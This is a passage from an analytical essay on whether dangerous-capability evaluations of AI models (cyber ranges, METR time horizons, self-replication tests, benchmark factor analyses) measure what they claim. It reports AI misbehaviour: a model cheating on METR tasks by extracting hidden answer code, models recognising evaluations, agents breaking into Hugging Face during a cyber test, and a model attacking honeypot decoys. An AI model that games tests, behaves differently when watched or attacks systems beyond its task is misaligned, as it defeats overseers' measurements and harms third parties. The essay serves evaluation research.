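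That reply supports using VCT as evidence about one obstacle, but it doesn't justify assuming that a model that outscores virologists on VCT would be as useful to a novice as a virologist. In the only large trial so far, models that outscored virologists on the test didn't measurably increase the number of novices who finished the work.

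## Do cyber and autonomy tests measure what AI agents can do outside the test?

Cyber evaluators can often test the dangerous task itself, while evaluators in biology have to substitute a harmless one. The web browser on a laboratory computer is the same program that everyone else uses, so an attack that works on one copy will usually work on another. Evaluators can therefore watch a model break into real software without harming anyone. They have a much harder time copying what surrounds the software, such as the staff who watch a company's network for intruders.

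### A 32-step attack on an invented company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models two kinds of cyber test. Narrow tasks, including capture-the-flag exercises, each test a specific skill, such as figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code. A *cyber range* is a simulated network with vulnerabilities, where the model must plan and carry out a whole attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps form nine milestones on the way to stealing data from a protected internal database.

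AISI gives the model hacking tools and lets it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It then reports how many attempts reached the end and how many steps the average attempt completed. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had finished an attempt, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

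The average number of steps completed is harder to interpret than the number of finished attempts. The three finished attempts account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, so the seven unfinished ones averaged about 18. A model that stops at step 18 may lack one skill or all the skills it would need afterwards, and its score would be the same either way. AISI had this problem with Cooling Tower, a range built around the systems that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it, but AISI warned that this didn't necessarily show weakness at attacking such systems, because the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections.

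AISI's later post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and finished 9 in total, the split would be 6 to 3 or wider about 37% of the time.

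A small gain in reliability at each step can also produce a large gain in completed attempts. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish 60%.

### What real networks have

AISI acknowledges that its ranges differ from real networks. They have no "active defenders and defensive tooling", and a model faces "no penalties" for actions that would set off an alarm on a real network. The attack starts after somebody has gained access to the network, and AISI explicitly tells the model to attack.

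These omissions could matter a lot over 32 steps. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each step carried a 5% chance that a defender would notice the model and shut it out. The model would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time, so one that finished 60% of its attempts on the undefended range would finish about 12% on a defended one. A model might behave more quietly if it expected someone to be watching, but AISI's range can't show this because noisy and quiet attacks get the same score.

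Testing without defenders may also change how models rank. A model that tries everything quickly could do better than a slower, more careful model on an undefended range, but worse on a defended one. AISI expects ranges without defences to stop distinguishing between the most capable models, and plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access, and that nobody can say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. This fits the evidence well. The ability to attack weakly defended networks is worrying on its own, since some real organisations have them. The range is a reasonably valid test of such attacks, but only a weak test of attacks on well-defended networks such as a bank's.

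Narrow tasks and ranges can also give different estimates of a model's ability. AISI compared open-weight models with the leading closed ones and found that one open-weight model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. Someone who had seen only the narrow-task results would have overestimated how well the model sustains a long attack.

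AISI has also tried models outside simulations. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how its engineers had models look for mistakes in the settings of AISI's own cloud system. This is closer to real conditions, but the models were working for the system's owner, and finding a weakness is only part of an attack.

### Measuring autonomy in hours

A cyber range produces a score for one attack. The other main approach combines results from many tasks of different lengths into a single figure, in hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure at METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. METR uses length because, according to its 2025 summary of the same title, agents often seem to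 have more trouble stringing together many actions than carrying out any single one.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), describes how METR estimates time horizons. METR has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with an automatic scorer. It times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, it couldn't get a valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks several times and records whether each attempt succeeds.

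The last step is to fit a logistic curve for each model. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's chance of completing it, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α is higher for more capable models, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the α and β that best fit the model's successes and failures. When the chance of success is 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0, so the horizon is the time at which α = β log₂ *t*, or *t* = 2^(α/β).

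Suppose a model has α = 6 and β = 1, with time in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes.

| Human time for the task | α − β log₂ *t* | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 4 | 98% |
| 16 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 256 minutes | −2 | 12% |

The same model's 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes. A second model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 would also have a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, but its 80% horizon would be about 13 minutes. Anyone who needs reliability would prefer the first model, although both have the same headline 50% horizon.

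The hours in a time horizon refer to how long people take. A model with a 12-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes, and METR's calculation ignores the model's own time. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on every task of that length. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent draws from the fitted curve. So a model at its 50% horizon tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. This weakens the argument that an attacker can make up for unreliability by retrying, because retrying helps much less when the model fails a task nearly every time.

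### Are the hours a good unit?

The time horizon is appealing because people understand hours better than percentages on an obscure test. But it is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions for the construct validity of such a measure. They assume that the first three hold, including that METR's tasks resemble real ones, and test the other two by asking how well human time predicts difficulty for AI and whether the prediction is equally good for tasks of every length.

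On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for models well overall, but tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. So a model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect the roughly straight-line relationship to continue beyond METR's longest tasks, which take people up to 30 hours.

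Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a much weaker predictor of whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time barely predicted success on video-understanding tasks, and another study that found little connection across a broad range of economically useful work. A horizon measured on coding tasks therefore can't be assumed to show how long a model can work alone on other kinds of tasks.

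The human times contain errors too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, accounts for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. This raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version, presumably because most of these errors affect old and new models alike. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than the horizon of any single model, which is what matters for a capability threshold.

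The measure also stops working when models can do nearly everything in the test. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Fitting the curve requires tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks.

AISI has the same problem with its cyber time horizons, which use an 80% success rate. Only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the maximum on its cyber ranges, and says that without this cap success rates would be too high to calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable over time, but it also means AISI measures what they can do with a small token budget. AISI acknowledges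 this and qualifies its results. For example, it estimates that with this setup and token budget, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and calculated three very different horizons from the same attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

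METR normally counts attempts that succeed by cheating as failures, but it also calculated results with them counted as successes or excluded. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, of which three succeed honestly, four succeed by cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 50% if they are excluded.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented case | METR's 50% horizon for Sol | What the number describes |
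|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3 of 10 | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) | How well the model does the work within the rules |
| Thrown out | 3 of 6 | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | How well it does the work when it doesn't cheat |
| Success | 7 of 10 | Over 270 hours | How well it gets a passing mark by any means |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress if the figure doubles every four months, which is roughly METR's recent trend. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the usual scoring rule puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Counting the cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6, but a fair comparison would rescore the other models in the same way.

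More attempts would narrow the interval around each of the three numbers but wouldn't make them agree, because each rule defines a different quantity. The usual rule mixes what the model can do with what it tends to do. A model that could finish a task without cheating but cheats anyway gets the same mark as one that can't do it at all. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so a change to the prompt could raise the horizon even if the model's skill stayed the same.

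METR's usual rule probably suits an employer who wants honest work better than it suits someone worried about dangerous capabilities. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is a cyber skill, and the rule lowers the score of a model that uses that skill. Counting the cheating as success isn't a good solution either, because stealing the answer to a programming problem shows little about programming ability. It would be better to report the cheating as a separate result.

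METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation. The conclusion may well be right, but the test that METR ran contributed little to it. OpenAI also reviewed the post before publication, although METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

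### From test tasks to real work

METR's researchers have listed ways in which its tasks differ from ordinary jobs, and Witkin quotes several in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task, which favours work with a clear right answer. The model doesn't have to deal with other agents, rarely has to save a limited resource, and is seldom penalised for a mistake. The last difference is similar to AISI's point about security alerts. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or pose severe risks. That seems too strong, since a model that can't do hour-long coding tasks in tidy conditions is unlikely to do month-long ones in untidy conditions.

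Data from inside AI companies allow a more direct check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have released on their own use of AI. He finds that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than on METR's suite. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

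This is close to criterion evidence, because it concerns the same quantity outside the test, and it counts against reading the horizon as a forecast of performance on real work. However, staff choose which tasks to give a model. If they hand over messier work as models improve, the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay flat while the models get better.

METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026, can't independently confirm that benchmark scores reflect real ability, because it measured improvement with an index of those scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated for 11 weeks and found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but such self-reports are weak evidence,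 since programmers have believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Even an accurate figure wouldn't measure what the models can do alone, because humans still directed the research and most of the acceleration came from models working as assistants.

METR has tried to make its suite more like real research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results from November 2026, and its full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring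 philosophical arguments.

Those results suggest that a time horizon measured on automatically scored tasks overstates how well models do work that needs judgement. How much this matters depends on the danger. Automating AI research requires choosing which questions to pursue, and success may take months to confirm. Breaking into a computer is much more like METR's original tasks, since the attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt worked.

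### Testing self-replication in parts

Evaluators can't safely let a model try to escape and survive on its own. They can instead divide self-replication into parts, such as copying the model's files to a new computer, paying for that computer and keeping the copy running, and test each part in a closed environment.

Testing the parts of self-replication separately works better for ruling the capability out than for establishing it. If a model always fails at a necessary part, it can't replicate unaided, unless the evaluators have overlooked another route. It could still replicate if a human accomplice did that part for it. But a model that succeeds at each of four parts 80% of the time would complete all four in a row only about 41% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and it can't retry. It might also fail to notice that one part has gone wrong before starting the next.

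METR has used the time horizon as a more indirect test. Its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR cited this estimate as part of its case that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, both for automating AI research and for "rogue replication". METR presumably reasoned that a model that fails at half of three-hour software tasks couldn't operate on its own for weeks. That argument is plausible, although nobody has shown how long a horizon replication would require. It also works only while horizons are short, and is much less reassuring about a model whose horizon might be 11 hours or 270 hours.

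### OpenAI's first Critical cyber designation

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the first model it had placed there. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

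On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported only that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. By September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI described some of the evidence it had gathered in between.

Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built an internal version with 20 serious vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version and used far fewer tokens.

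Neither score shows that the threshold has been met, because both benchmarks use known vulnerabilities and the first condition concerns unknown ones. A perfect score is also weak evidence of how far the model's ability extends beyond the test. During the internal test, however, Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. That result is better evidence than the score because those vulnerabilities were not in any answer key.

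The rest of the evidence came from experts who had the model work on real software with strong protections. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks on both. A working attack on the browser shows directly that the model can break it, without a benchmark score to interpret, but biology tests have no safe equivalent.

The threshold requires "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's announcement describes only one browser and one operating system. It also does not explain how much the experts guided the model or how many targets the model failed to break. Both systems are difficult targets, so it is reasonable to expect success on others, but that is a judgement by the company's staff. The evidence bears mainly on the threshold's first condition. Attacking a defended organisation from start to finish is a different task, and AISI's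 ranges for testing it still lack defenders.

A benchmark of unknown vulnerabilities would make these demonstrations easier to compare across models, but it would be expensive. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that his company would have to buy the vulnerabilities on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with governments. Each vulnerability would also stop being unknown once somebody reported it and the vendor fixed it.

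### When agents left the test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models as agents on a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Indian Express mentions several other hacking incidents in 2026 that involved autonomous agents.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that, at least once, agents could compromise a working company that they had no instructions to attack. Nobody at the company had set up its systems to help the models. The incident therefore answers one doubt about cyber tests, that models succeed on ranges only because evaluators plant the vulnerabilities and remove the defenders.

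Known incidents are weak evidence that cyber scores predict what happens outside the test. To check whether they do, evaluators would need to know how often models with different scores attack real systems under similar conditions, and how often those attacks fail. Incidents come to light because an attack succeeded and somebody noticed, so they don't show the failure rate. If one model has caused three incidents and another none, the first may be more capable, or its developer may have run it a hundred times as often with weaker barriers.

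The evaluation environment was supposed to keep agents away from outside systems, and its failure to do so also contributed to the incident. Afterwards, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. It also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. A model's record of incidents therefore depends partly on how well its developer contains it, much as a range score depends on the token budget.

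The incident also exposes a problem with scoring. Evaluators usually count an agent as having failed if it attacks surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. Its score may therefore fall when it demonstrates a more dangerous ability than the one they meant to test. METR saw a mild form of this problem when Sol cheated.

OpenAI turned the incident into a new test. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added "honeypots", decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards used in public products, targeted them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra is more capable at cyberattacks than Sol, so the difference must come from what the models tend to do, and a developer that tracked only capability would have missed it.

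Astra attacked none of the decoys in OpenAI's honeypot tests, but it may have behaved well because it recognised them as tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are learning to tell when they are being evaluated, and METR saw substantial awareness of this kind in Sol. The result could also be luck if OpenAI ran too few tests. A model that attacks decoys nearly 6% of the time could go through 50 tests without attacking any. At that rate, a developer running thousands of agents at once would expect many of them to attempt attacks.

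## Do the scores show separate dangerous capabilities or one general ability?

AI developers set separate thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and they run separate tests for each. This makes sense only if the tests measure at least somewhat different things. But newer AI models usually beat older ones at virology questions, hacking exercises and programming tasks. If each test mostly measures general ability, a high virology score shows little beyond that ability, and we could have predicted it from the model's mathematics score.

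### Separating subject from format

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check whether tests measure different things. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and puts the correlations between all the measurements in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. For dangerous capabilities, the traits could be virology and cyberattack skill, and the methods could be multiple-choice questions and agent tasks, which would give four tests.

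*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) takes three checks from Campbell and Fiske. Tests of the same trait should correlate strongly even when their methods differ, which is convergent evidence. They should also correlate more strongly than tests of different traits do, which is discriminant evidence. Tests of different traits shouldn't correlate much more strongly just because they share a method.

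The table gives invented correlations for three of the six pairs of tests, under three different assumptions about what drives the scores.

| Pair of tests | What they share | Separate capabilities | Mostly format | Mostly general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions and virology agent tasks | Subject | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Virology questions and cyber questions | Format | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
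| Virology questions and cyber agent tasks | Neither | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.84 |

The general-ability column shows why convergent evidence isn't enough to establish a separate virology capability. The two virology tests correlate at 0.85, but scores on virology questions correlate just as strongly with scores on cyber tests.

Evaluators would have trouble filling in this table with the tests they use most, because biology tests are often question sets and cyber tests are often agent tasks. If a model does well in biology and badly in cyber, it could be better at biology or just better at answering questions. But WMDP includes multiple-choice questions on computer security, and SecureBio's ABC-Bench has agent tasks in biology, so evaluators could fill in the table with existing tests.

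### The one-factor model

The simplest way to express the idea of a single general ability is the one-factor model:

x_ij = λ_j θ_i + e_ij

- x_ij is the score of AI model *i* on test *j*, rescaled so that each test has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
- θ_i is the general ability of AI model *i*, on the same kind of scale. Nobody can observe it directly.
- λ_j is the *loading* of test *j*, meaning how strongly its scores depend on general ability.
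- e_ij is the error, which covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck, the wording of the questions and any skill that only this test requires.

In a one-factor model, if the errors are unrelated to general ability and to each other, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72. Researchers can test the model by comparing these predictions with the observed correlations. Suppose two virology tests each have a loading of 0.9 but correlate at 0.90 instead of the predicted 0.81. The tests must then share something besides general ability, which could be virology knowledge or a multiple-choice format.

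Researchers can separate virology skill from general ability by adding a second factor, so that each test has one loading on general ability and another on virology. But this requires several virology tests. With only one, any skill specific to virology ends up in the error term, and researchers can't distinguish it from luck.

### Correcting for measurement error

Random error makes two tests correlate less than the attributes behind them do. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that doesn't come from random error. It is roughly the correlation we would expect between two equivalent versions of the test. If we know the reliability of both tests, we can estimate the correlation between the underlying attributes:

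corrected correlation = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation between tests *x* and *y*, and r_xx and r_yy are their reliabilities.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a virology test has a correlation of 0.90 with a general index of AI capability, and that both have a reliability of 0.92. Correcting for measurement error raises the correlation to 0.90 / 0.92, or about 0.98. Squaring this suggests that virology ability and general ability share about 96% of their variance. If virology scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a model's underlying virology ability would typically be within about 3 points of the level predicted from its general ability. Among these models, the test would add little information about virology ability beyond what the index already provides.

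Virology could still be a distinct capability even if models' virology scores had a correlation of 0.90 with their general ability. The correlation describes only the models in the sample, and perhaps no developer had yet trained a model on far more virology than is usual for its level of general ability. The correlation also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If every model's virology score rose by 20 points, the correlation would still be 0.90, although the models might have become much more dangerous.

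The corrected figure is also quite sensitive to the reliabilities. If both were 0.97, the corrected correlation would be 0.93, and the attributes would share 86% of their variance. If both were 0.88, it would be 1.02, which is above the maximum of 1 for a correlation, so one of the estimates would have to be wrong. The formula also assumes that errors on the test and the index are unrelated. If both use multiple-choice questions, some of their agreement comes from the format, and the correction inflates that agreement further.

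### Safetywashing, and a larger study two years later

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had a related worry about safety tests, which they called "safetywashing" in their paper *Safetywashing*: ordinary gains in capability can be presented as progress on safety. To see how easily this could happen, they collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that differed most between models. This single capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variance.

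Ren and colleagues then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capabilities score. MT-Bench, a conversation test that some researchers used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the capabilities score, while the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 0.68 on average. A developer could therefore improve its "alignment" result by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with capabilities, though they noted that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

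Desai and colleagues followed up with a broader study in September 2026. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 about capabilities such as reasoning and 39 about safety concepts such as bias and refusal. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best models barely outscored the median model and four because the scores depended too much on whether models followed the answer format. With the other 48, they tested whether benchmarks meant to measure the same concept ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure different concepts.

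The capability benchmarks had good convergent evidence but poor discriminant evidence. Scores on knowledge tests agreed with scores on reasoning tests about as well as scores within each type agreed with one another. Desai and colleagues also tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, using either one ability shared by two benchmarks or a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved accuracy by 0.011 for a knowledge test paired with a reasoning test and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. By this measure, two reasoning tests differed slightly more from each other than a reasoning test did from a knowledge test.

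The method can find separate abilities when they exist. Refusal tests measure whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal tests measure whether it wrongly declines harmless ones. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and using separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062.

Among reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format also predicted agreement, about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. This comparison is slightly biased against concepts, because most of the tests that used a language model as the judge were refusal tests, so format and concept largely overlapped. But one refusal test used multiple-choice questions, and its rankings were closer to other multiple-choice tests' rankings than to those of judge-scored refusal tests.

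The safetywashing result has mostly held up. Scores on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more with scores on capability benchmarks than with one another. In one question on BBQ, a bias test, a model reads only that Maria and John often go to the gym together and then has to say who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly, and BBQ accuracy correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

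Desai and colleagues' only test of weapons-related knowledge was WMDP, which they grouped with tests of unsafe behaviour such as sycophancy. They counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions they used, so its score partly measured refusal and couldn't have exceeded 33.4% however much it knew. The study also left out every test that takes more than one exchange, so it doesn't cover cyber ranges or other agent tasks.

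### Why unrelated skills rise together

The main difficulty in interpreting all these correlations is that AI models differ mostly in how large and how new they are. A developer with more computing power, more data and better methods usually produces a model that is better at nearly everything. Unrelated skills can therefore improve together, just as shoe size and vocabulary both increase as children get older.

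Suppose virology skill and cyber skill each correlate at 0.95 with the scale of training and are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation with each other will then be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. That is as high as the invented correlation between the virology test and the general index, even though we assumed the two skills are separate. Among models trained at the same scale, the correlation would be zero.

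Ryan Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adjusts for model size in the results of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed what he could predict from each model's size, measured by its number of parameters (adjustable values). Size therefore explained some of the correlation but left much of it unexplained.

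Kearns also proposed a "structured capabilities model", in which each capability depends partly on size:

f_ik = w_k log(n_i) + u_ik

Here f_ik is AI model *i*'s level of capability *k*, n_i is its number of parameters, w_k is how much that capability grows with size, and u_ik is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain. The benchmark scores depend on these capabilities plus error, much as in the one-factor model but with five factors.

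In an ordinary factor analysis of the same data, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and it rose with model size. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was an artifact of model size.

His own comparisons don't quite support this conclusion. Unlike the ordinary model, the structured model includes size and also applies a logistic transformation, which stretches scores near the top and bottom of the scale. When he applied the transformation without including size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. So the transformation broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. The structured model also predicted scores on held-back tasks better on average than an older method did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

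*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, August 2026) analysed the newer commercial models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Their developers mostly don't disclose parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The data covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or have a model act as an agent. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks.

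Zhu had fixed four hypotheses before the analysis, two of which bear directly on whether there is one ability or several:

- **A dominant factor.** When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, well above the 50% that the hypothesis required. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor.
- **A separate economic factor.** The economic benchmarks didn't form one. Zhu kept only factors stronger than those that random data of the same size would produce, and only the general factor passed.

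Adjusting for release date lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 33 percentage points to a rise of about 5. So although models' scores on the factor track release date, the data can't establish that adjusting for date makes the factor less dominant.

The two studies also show how much the size of a general factor depends on the analysis. A logistic transformation broke up the dominant factor in Kearns's data, but a similar one raised the first factor's share to 91.8% in Zhu's. Earlier researchers also disagreed about the number of factors, which can depend as much on the rule for deciding how many to keep as on the data. Zhu reports that Burnell and colleagues found three factors across 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues found eight across 60.

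Better statistics can't fully solve this problem. If larger models have more general ability, adjusting for size removes some of the correlation caused by that ability along with the coincidental correlation. Zhu makes the same point about release date, since newer models are better partly because of real progress. Any correlation that remains after the adjustment could come from general ability or from something nobody measured, such as the quality of the training data.

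A training experiment would be more informative than correlations between scores. If removing virology texts from a model's training data lowered only its virology score, that would be good evidence of a distinct capability, even if virology and general scores correlate at 0.98 across all the models on the market. A coding model that matches virologists on a virology test is weaker evidence of one general ability, because its training data may have included plenty of biology.

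### What an audit of refusal adds

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) audited HarmBench and found that its single score reflects several attributes. However, HarmBench measures whether models comply with harmful requests, not whether they have dangerous capabilities. A model that knows how to make a weapon but always refuses to explain would get the same perfect score as a model that doesn't know how and also refuses.

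Researchers used the answers of 81 AI models to 398 requests. In each of five rounds, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them from the rest. They scored the predictions by log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily and is lower for better predictions. The best statistical model with a single refusal tendency had a log-loss of 0.322. Log-loss fell to 0.258 with three tendencies (for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text) and to 0.255 with seven, one for each subject.

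Refusal of copyright requests was the least closely related to refusal in other subject areas, probably because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends on whether it memorised the text. Correlations among the other areas were higher, often between about 0.65 and 0.85. But even without the copyright requests, two tendencies predicted the answers better than one.

Stewart and colleagues also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. If HarmBench measured a single tendency, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall score should have been equally likely to refuse any given request, but on 13 requests they were not. When the researchers matched models separately on the three kinds of request, only one such difference remained. This suggests that the overall score combined different behaviours, although real differences between the developers could also have contributed.

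A developer can train a model to refuse one kind of request more than another, whatever the model knows, so these results don't show that virology and hacking are separate capabilities. The results are still an example of what researchers can learn from individual answers rather than averages. If developers released their models' answers to each question on dangerous-capability tests, outsiders could look for separate factors in the same way.

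### If the score still predicts harm

A defender of domain tests could say it matters little if a virology test mostly measures general ability, because general ability may be exactly what makes a model useful to a weapon maker. If models with higher virology scores help beginners more, the score is a good warning sign whatever it measures.

A danger threshold concerns how much a model can help with one kind of harm, and a general capability index doesn't show whether the model can diagnose a failed virus culture. A virology test could help decide where in the ranking the danger begins, even if it ranks models exactly as the index does.

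But the reply holds only if the score predicts a harmful outcome, and in biology there is little evidence that it does. In the largest laboratory trial, models that had outscored virologists didn't measurably increase the number of beginners who finished the work. To be worth running, a domain test should also predict the outcome better than the general index does alone, a property psychologists call *incremental validity*.

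Zhu tested something close to this. For each economic benchmark, he predicted models' scores from the other 11 benchmarks, which he either averaged into one index or reduced to three factors. The index explained 77% of the variation, and the three factors explained 81%. This suggests that one index misses some relevant information, at least with the linear methods, which fitted best. With tree-based methods, the index did better than the factors. The 11 benchmarks included the remaining economic ones, and Zhu predicted only benchmark scores, not outcomes outside a test.

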